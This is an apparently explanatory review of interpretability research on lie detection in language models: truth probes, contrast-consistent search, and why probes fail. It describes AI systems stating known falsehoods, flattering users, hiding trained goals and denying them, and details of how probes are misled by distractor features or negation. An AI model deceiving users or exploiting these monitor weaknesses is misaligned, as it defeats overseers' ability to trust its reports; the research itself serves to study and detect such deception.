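# Detecting from internals when a language model represents one answer and states another

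## What it means for a model to represent one answer and give another

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It computes each prediction using internal numbers called activations, which can contain evidence for one answer while the text gives another. For example, a model may write that the capital of Australia is Sydney while a simple classifier reading its activations picks out Canberra. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model holds internally but does not reveal in its answers. They want to read this information because a model's answers sometimes can't be trusted. A developer who asks a model whether it has a hidden goal cannot simply trust the reply, and the model's activations would provide a second source of evidence.

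A mismatch between a model's activations and its text does not prove that the model is lying. The same wrong answer can come from a misleading document, an insistent user or a role the model is playing in a story, and sometimes the model has no better answer stored. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know something about how a model arrives at an answer, and then need a way to establish what it believes.

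### From prompt to answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token's position. This running sum is called the residual stream. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position.

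Two kinds of component write to the stream in each layer. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one: it gives each position a weight and adds up what it reads there in proportion to the weights. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x)

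x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, describe the common view of feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory, in which one set of weights detects a pattern in the stream and a second set writes the associated content back. On this view an answer can reach the end of the prompt by two routes. Attention heads can carry it over from a document in the prompt, or feed-forward blocks can supply it from what the model learned in training. In practice the routes mix, because heads also move facts that feed-forward blocks retrieved at earlier positions.

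After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a large matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It uses the final position because each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to pick a token. If "Sydney" gets a logit of 14.2 and "Canberra" 12.9, the logit margin, which is the difference between the model's own output scores for two candidate answers, is 1.3. That makes "Sydney" about 3.7 times as likely as "Canberra" (e to the power 1.3), but the output text shows only the chosen token and not the margin.

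Since every component only adds to the stream, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term per attention head, one per feed-forward block and one for the original token. Researchers can use these terms to examine which parts of the model raised the logit for "Sydney" and which raised the logit for "Canberra".

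### Probes and how to read their scores

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and fit the classifier to those vectors. The language model itself stays frozen. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

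score = w·h + b

where h is the saved vector, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Take a toy stream of three numbers instead of 4,096, with w = (0.8, −0.4, 1) and b = −1.5. If "The capital of Australia is Canberra" produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.73 that the statement is true. If the version with "Sydney" produces h = (0.5, 1, −0.2), the score is −1.7 and the probability 0.15.

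Logistic regression finds w by searching for the weights that make the training labels most probable. A difference-in-means probe computes w directly, as the direction from the average activation of the false examples to the average of the true ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) compared both methods. The training labels determine what the probe detects. A truth probe is trained on statements labeled true or false. A knowledge-source probe is trained to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory.

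A lie detector that scores answers needs a threshold above which it flags an answer as a lie. If it gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three lies, a recall of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the three honest answers, a false-positive rate of 33%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, which is also 67% in this example. A detector that passes every answer has high plain accuracy when most answers are honest, but its balanced accuracy is always 50%.

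AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six scores above make nine pairs of a lie and an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.78. At a threshold of 0.95 the detector flags nothing, so balanced accuracy drops to 50% while AUROC stays at 0.78. A detector can therefore rank cases well and still fail in use because its threshold is badly chosen. As an example of good performance, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports one probe with 94% recall at a 3% false-positive rate, a balanced accuracy of 95.5%.

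### Six causes of one wrong answer

Studies of wrong answers distinguish between parametric and contextual knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can produce without help from the prompt. Contextual knowledge is what the prompt supplies, such as a retrieved document or a user's claim. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) makes the same distinction. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the prompt contradicts what the model would answer from memory.

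Conflicts between a model's memory and a document are common. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), models first answered questions without a document, and the researchers kept the questions where the answer disagreed with a real document. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, 33% of the items conflicted for Llama2-7B and 15% for the larger Mixtral-8x7B. On questions about news articles, 82% and 78% conflicted. The model's memory was probably wrong in many of these cases, so parametric knowledge is not necessarily true.

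Now let a model answer "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. At least six causes could lie behind it.

| Cause | How "Sydney" comes about | Does the model privately disagree? | Is it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model learned the wrong capital in training | No | No |
| Poor readout | Inner layers carry "Canberra", but the output favours the more familiar city | Yes | No |
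| Obedience to a document | A page in the prompt names Sydney | Often | Not if the task is to report the page |
| Agreement with a user | The user writes that it is surely Sydney | Often | Yes, if the model still holds that it is Canberra |
| Playing a character | The prompt asks for a tourist who gets everything wrong | Usually | Disputed |
| Lying | The model has some reason to leave the user misinformed | Yes | Yes |

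Reading a model's activations cannot recover an answer the model never learned in training. A model can also represent an answer but fail to use it when producing its output, so a mismatch between the represented and stated answers does not by itself show deception. Training rewards a model for predicting probable text, and the most probable next word can differ from the best-supported answer even when the model has nothing like a motive.

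Cases where the competing answer comes from a document or a user are harder, because what the document or user says is also evidence. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) cites earlier findings that models may prefer the prompt's answer to the remembered one, and that the relevance, length and number of the passages influence them. Some of this is reasonable. A model that reads a credible report that a country's capital has moved should change its answer, and once it has, its internal and stated answers no longer disagree. Agreement with users has a less reasonable cause. Mallen and Belrose attribute AI assistants' tendency to go along with users' misconceptions to overreliance on human feedback in training.

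In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test meant to separate honesty from accuracy. The model played a Secret Service agent whose facility had been breached, and the President asked whether everything was secure. It assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and if it was only playing a part, it was no more deceptive than an actor speaking false lines. Across the MASK prompts, the model almost always returned to its usual identity when told to stop roleplaying.

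A plain system prompt telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, had a different effect. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise and conclude that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. The two set-ups look alike from the outside because in both a prompt assigns an identity and the model says something untrue.

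### Lying without deceptive intent

Most detection studies define their target narrowly, leaving out motive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count as a lie a false statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues call their target a knowing falsehood. A model's final response contains one if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that precedes the response, including any private reasoning. This definition doesn't require the statement to be actually false, so a model convinced that the capital of Australia is Sydney would be stating a knowing falsehood if it answered "Canberra".

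In ordinary usage, deception also requires an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish it from simpler forms using levels of deception taken from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance alone. An opossum plays dead as a reflex, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing much the same. Of these examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player chooses it based on what the opponent will think.

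Stating a known falsehood and deceiving strategically overlap, but each can occur without the other. A model can state a known falsehood with no wish to mislead, for instance when an experimenter has forced the words into its reply. It can also mislead with a true statement, such as "Sydney is the largest city" in reply to someone who wants to know Australia's capital. Smith and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a detector of known falsehoods would catch all strategic deception because deceiving requires the ability to state such falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues expressly exclude misleading truths from their definition.

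### Establishing what a model believes

The narrow definition doesn't require intent, but it still requires belief, and whether language models have beliefs is contested. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked about each case in 16 ways, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then checked whether one number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For highly capable models, this number ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much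 less predictable.

So "belief" is a reasonable word for what strong models do. But the result does not cover hidden beliefs, because a model that told the same lie in all 16 formats would look just as coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard, under which an internal representation is belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model uses it to produce its output. Researchers disagree about whether truth probes find anything that meets this standard.

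Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement.

**Clear evidence in the context.** If a tool has just returned the line "Capital: Canberra" and the model reports "Sydney", the transcript shows that the report is false. Cooney and colleagues call this a contextual falsehood. It is easy to label because the label holds for any competent model. They treat well-known facts, such as the capital of Australia, almost the same way. The label assumes that the model believes what is in its prompt. But they note that a model may not fully adopt an implausible claim from its context, and the Secret Service scenario suggests that a model can take a stated fact as part of a fiction.

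In **neutral elicitation**, the researcher removes the pressure, hint or incentive under study, changes as little else as possible, and records the model's default answer. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same letter in all ten neutral runs, then added a hint towards another letter. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a similar test for knowledge conflicts, counting a fact as the model's own only if the model gives the same answer to every rewording of the question and rejects the alternatives, though the paper acknowledges that some agreement with the questioner can still pass. A deeper problem is that consistent answers to the neutral prompt show only what the model believes under that prompt. The belief may not survive the added sentence, as the Qwen prompt showed, and a hint may be a good reason to reconsider.

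**Belief instilled by training.** A model may have learned a statement in its original training, or researchers may have instilled it deliberately. The second method produces a model organism, which is a model trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal that it denies. The formal condition for an instilled belief is that the model could not have done well on its training data without internalising the statement. This is difficult to guarantee because training shapes outputs, and a model can learn to produce the right outputs without holding the belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about. They then trained their own organisms. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these and suspect that one of them does not always hold its belief either.

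Better evidence comes from tasks where a belief matters but nobody asks about it. Cooney and colleagues trained an organism to believe that its user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When translating a first-person English sentence into French, it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". On such tests, organisms of this type built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78% of cases, and those built on the earlier Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. The tests made gender relevant without always requiring it, so even a model with a firm belief would score below 100%.

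It can also be unclear whether a belief belongs to the whole model or only to the persona active in one conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model organism to promote a cloud provider only to paying customers, and to deny doing so. The model also denies the goal when a free user asks about it, and the researchers suggest that the persona active in that conversation may believe the denial. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, which is a reason to attribute some beliefs to a single conversation instead of the whole model.

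### The circularity of testing a lie detector

To test a lie detector, researchers need transcripts they can confidently label as lies, which requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says. The model's answer does not show this, and follow-up questions may not either, because a model that is keeping up a lie can lie again. The researchers therefore need some other evidence of the belief, and any method that supplies it already works as a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues conclude that a test set can contain only lies that some method catches in at least some setting. This excludes lies that no known method catches, which matter most for safety.

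Cooney and colleagues introduced this bias into their own model organisms. To confirm each hidden belief, they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and discarded runs in which the belief did not appear there. This selection gives an advantage to any detector that reads the chain of thought. The researchers leave open whether making a belief visible to one method also makes it easier for others to detect. If it does, probe scores on such test sets would also be too high.

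Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described an early version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, and the task is to get the system to report it.

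One approach is to train an add-on, the "reporter", to answer questions from the predictor's internal computations, using cases simple enough for people to label. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would reach. Both give the same answers on cases that people judge correctly, so people cannot use those cases to distinguish them. Their answers differ when someone has fooled the camera. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

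Mallen and Belrose turned this into a research programme for language models, which looks for patterns in the activations that track the truth even when the output is false. A truth probe is a small reporter and has the same ambiguity, since a probe trained on statements that people can check may have learned what people would say about them. If a model represents "Canberra" only in contexts where it would also answer "Canberra", no choice of training data will let a probe find that answer when the model says "Sydney". Probing can work if the model still represents "Canberra" when it answers "Sydney", which Mallen and Belrose call context-independent knowledge.

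## Probes trained on true and false statements

The most direct way to build a truth probe is to train it on statements labeled by whether they are true, rather than by whether the model represents them as true. Researchers using this method assume that a competent model represents easy facts correctly. If it does, a probe that separates "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may be detecting which statement the model represents as true. Most early research used this design, and most disputes about it concern what else such a probe might be detecting.

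### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started by arguing that a model that predicts text well should represent whether the sentence it has just processed is true, because that affects what is likely to come next. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by text calling the idea a misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about other planets.

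Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later reproduced this effect in a one-layer transformer. Their training data grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The network quickly memorised individual facts. After much longer training, it developed a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, and this lowered its prediction error. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

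Azaria and Mitchell looked for such a signal in larger models, using 6,084 sentences they wrote about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false sentences by replacing a value in a table of facts with one from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning the facts of one topic. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. At OPT's best layer, accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities.

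The same classifier reached only 54% on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the sentences did not reveal the labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that every probe score needs to be compared with a "floor" of this kind, which measures how well simple features of the input predict the label. Garg rechecked four well-known probing claims, one about truth, against floors computed from the text alone. Some claims held up, but for others the text largely explained the probe scores.

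### Contrast-consistent search

A few months before Azaria and Mitchell's work, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues had in mind future models that know things people cannot check. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

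Take the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" The researchers write it out once with the answer "Yes" (call this text x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and save the activations for each. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each vector into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

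consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement would also have zero consistency loss, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. For the Canberra question, five possible probes would score as follows.

| p(x⁺), "Yes" | p(x⁻), "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
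|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

CCS gets its final answer by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.75 for the probe in the top row. The two best probes in the table have the same loss but give opposite answers, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but cannot show which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each test under both ways of labelling the groups and kept the higher accuracy, so the CCS accuracy they report cannot fall below 50%.

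Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model Burns and colleagues tested that has the same basic design as current chat models. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This didn't mislead most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA's activations stayed high, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe can still find the right answer when the model's output shifts to a wrong one.

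### Why probes failed on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes and CCS on LLaMA 30b. They argued that beliefs should be consistent under negation, since someone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should reject the claim that it doesn't. When they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes and tested them on negated versions of the original sentences, five of the six did worse than chance. Probes trained on more data, including the original scientific facts and a set of negated statements about companies, still had poor accuracy on the negated scientific facts. CCS probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

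A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so these probes, which scored below that, must have picked up a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that one such feature could be close association. For example, Paris and France are closely associated, and both appear in the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

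Marks and Tegmark studied how Llama 2 models of three sizes represent true and false statements, using short, unambiguous statements in fixed templates. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and aligned in still later ones. Model size had a similar effect, since the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite in the 13B model and aligned in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models, and perhaps later layers, represent something more abstract than association.

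Negated statements also help rule out the explanation that truth probes only measure how probable a text is. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.85 for the city statements. For their negations the correlation is −0.63, because a model assigns high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets cannot be relying on probability alone.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failures with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

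τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. If all the training sentences are affirmative, s is always +1, and a probe has no way of telling the two directions apart. Suppose that it draws 1 point of its score from t_G and 2 points from t_P. A true affirmative sentence scores 1 + 2 = 3 and a false one −3, which is correct. A true negated sentence scores 1 − 2 = −1 and a false one +1, so the probe gets every negated sentence backwards. Training on both kinds of sentence lets the probe isolate t_G. The resulting lie detector described in *Truth is Universal* separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

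Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that these results depend on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. The two directions therefore look like a stage in the computation rather than a fixed property of how models store truth.

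But the choice of layer does not explain everything. Levinstein and Herrmann probed three late layers of LLaMA 30b, where on this account negation should no longer cause trouble. They also used an older model and, for the supervised tests, a nonlinear probe. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

### Other features that look like truth

CCS also faced an objection of principle. Burns and colleagues had reasoned that few features other than truth would satisfy their losses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains the letter "z" and 0 if it does not, and take the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its losses are

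consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

because either h or 1 − h is always 0. This probe is perfect by the standard of CCS and has nothing to do with truth. The proof does not show that training would ever find it, or that a linear probe could even compute h from the activations. Which feature CCS finds in practice depends on which features stand out there.

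Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to prompts to see what the probes would learn. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell Banana from Shed instead, as had simpler methods that look for the largest difference in the activations. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film. In another version, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

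In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that a probe could predict her stated opinion just by checking whether two words in the prompt match. The experiments still undermine the reason for trusting CCS, because its predictions mostly agreed with those of principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores logical consistency. The consistency loss therefore seems to have contributed little.

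Farquhar and colleagues doubt the proposal that a model has only a few truth-like features, few enough for researchers to list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. No one has counted how many such features a model has.

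*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS tacitly assumes that knowledge is the most salient feature left once normalisation has removed the "Yes"/"No" difference. It tries to repair the method with a different normalisation that makes competing features less salient. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check whether a CCS probe stays consistent when they replace a statement with its opposite. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt". This worsened the scores in models whose readings had been consistent, which suggests that those readings depended on the meaning of "not". However, they tested harmful and harmless claims about social groups rather than plain facts. A probe that tracked Alice's opinions could also pass the consistency test if she held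 them consistently.

Labels reduce this problem but do not remove it. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that match truth on any set of statements people can label with confidence, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. A probe that tracked one of these properties, like the "human simulator" of Christiano and colleagues, would score as well as one that tracked truth. If some labels were wrong, a probe for common belief would even score higher, because it would also predict people's mistakes.

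Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against reading a probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. If a CCS probe gives 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, the confidence loss is 0.4² = 0.16. Moving to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1 even if the model is uncertain.

### How far a truth direction generalises

If models have a single truth direction, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on others. Poulis and colleagues found that this held for simple facts but not for statements that take several steps to check. A probe trained on claims about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below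 0.65 on sums with three. They did not record the models' own answers, so it is unclear whether the models computed an answer for the longer sums that the probes failed to detect, or never computed one.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail on the same statements in a conversation.

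The broadest test so far is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action described in a sentence is wrong)

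Each kind of statement had about 1,200 examples, except the ethical kind, which had 4,000. The researchers then built two sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, they asked the model science and mathematics questions with a neutral prompt, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A case counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Its honest counterpart had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer. For the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. They also used three existing tests of deception in which a model produces its own lies.

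The main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, with logistic regression on activations from layer 33.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
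| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | About as good as the best single probe |

Ying and colleagues conclude that models have a range of truth directions, from ones that work for only one subject to ones that work for all. To isolate the narrow ones, they removed the directions that worked on every set from the activations, then trained probes on single subjects. These probes still worked well on their own subjects but were close to chance on the rest. So a probe may fail on new material because its training data led it to a narrow direction, even if the model also has a general one.

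The result for joint training is weaker evidence than it looks. That probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, and a linear probe that uses 8,192 numbers can combine several separate signals into one score. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend of narrow ones, and they warn that a broadly trained detector could still miss a new type of deception.

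Neutral elicitation is also a problem for the sycophantic set, because a model may have good reason to change its answer when a Stanford physics professor gives a different one. The 70B model switched in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident, but one would expect this pattern from either honest updating or flattery. If some of the "lies" were sincere, a truth probe was right not to flag them. Restricting the set to questions that the model had first answered correctly made little difference to the transfer scores, but a model can also be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. The probe trained on this set does not settle whether the switches were lies either, because it may only detect that the user's answer differs from the one the model would have given.

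Training a base model to be a chat assistant seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues think this shift might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they have only shown that the two occur together.

### The diagonal argument

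*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no probe can capture truth completely, however good its training data. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate.

1. Suppose that a probe outputs TRUE for every true English sentence and FALSE for every false one.
2. English can describe the probe and its outputs, so it contains the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." Call it S.
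3. If S is true, the probe outputs FALSE, because that is what S claims. By the first premise it should output TRUE.
4. If S is false, the probe does not output FALSE, so it outputs TRUE. By the first premise it should output FALSE.
5. Both cases contradict the first premise, so no such probe exists.

One way to avoid the liar paradox is to allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The sentence "This sentence is not true" then has a value x that must equal 1 − x, so x = 1/2. But Jansma points out that the paradox returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5", which is plainly true if its score is below 0.5 and plainly false otherwise. Blocking this version would require removing exact claims about truth scores from the language.

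The argument is valid, but it does not rule out a detector that only needs to work on ordinary claims. It refutes the first premise, which requires a correct verdict on every sentence, with a sentence S that is about the probe itself. In practice a probe will output something for S, and if it outputs TRUE, then S is false and the probe has made one mistake. A human fact-checker would be in the same position when asked to rule on "The fact-checker will call this sentence false". The argument implies nothing about sentences on capital cities or on what a tool returned. Jansma's own small test fits this reading, since a probe on Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences, was right on 94% of 36 new ones and gave erratic scores only on the paradoxical sentences. The negation failures and the sycophantic lies are more serious for lie detection because they involve sentences that a model might write.

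### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark tested where information about truth affects the output. They had Llama 2 13B label statements TRUE or FALSE. They ran it on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved the residual stream vectors. They then ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in one saved vector at a time, and measured how far the output moved towards TRUE. The swap had a large effect at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt. The vectors at the end of the statement seemed to hold a summary of whether it was true, so Marks and Tegmark trained their probes there.

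They also argued that the usual training method, logistic regression, can miss the direction the model uses. In a toy two-dimensional activation space, truth might move a point by (2, 0), falsehood by (−2, 0), and an unrelated feature by either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The true statements then lie at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and the false ones at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). Logistic regression finds the direction with the widest gap between the two groups, which is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the truth direction. The difference of means is (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. The direction (1, −1) may classify similar data better because it cancels the unrelated feature, but truth does not move the activations along it.

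By changing activations along the probe directions, Marks and Tegmark got the model to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Difference-of-means directions had the strongest influence on the output. These interventions are good evidence that the model used the information the probes found when its task was to judge a statement. The evidence is weaker for answering open questions. Ying and colleagues gave a Llama 8B model 1,024 factual questions and compared the log-probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one. Pushing along narrow truth directions shifted the difference toward the correct answer by 0.05 on average, which raises its odds by about 5%. Pushing along the general direction shifted the difference toward the wrong answer by 0.07. The narrow directions mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured and did not turn wrong answers into right ones.

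Probes can therefore decode truth for simple statements that people can label, and in the middle layers of recent models they can still do so when the statements are negated. This falls short of the standard for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed, which also requires a representation to be uniform across subjects and to guide the output. More statements of the same kind cannot close the gap, because their labels don't depend on what the model believes. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is labeled false even if a model believes it, so a probe that agrees with the label has matched the truth but not necessarily the model's belief.

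## Comparing what a probe can read with what the model answers

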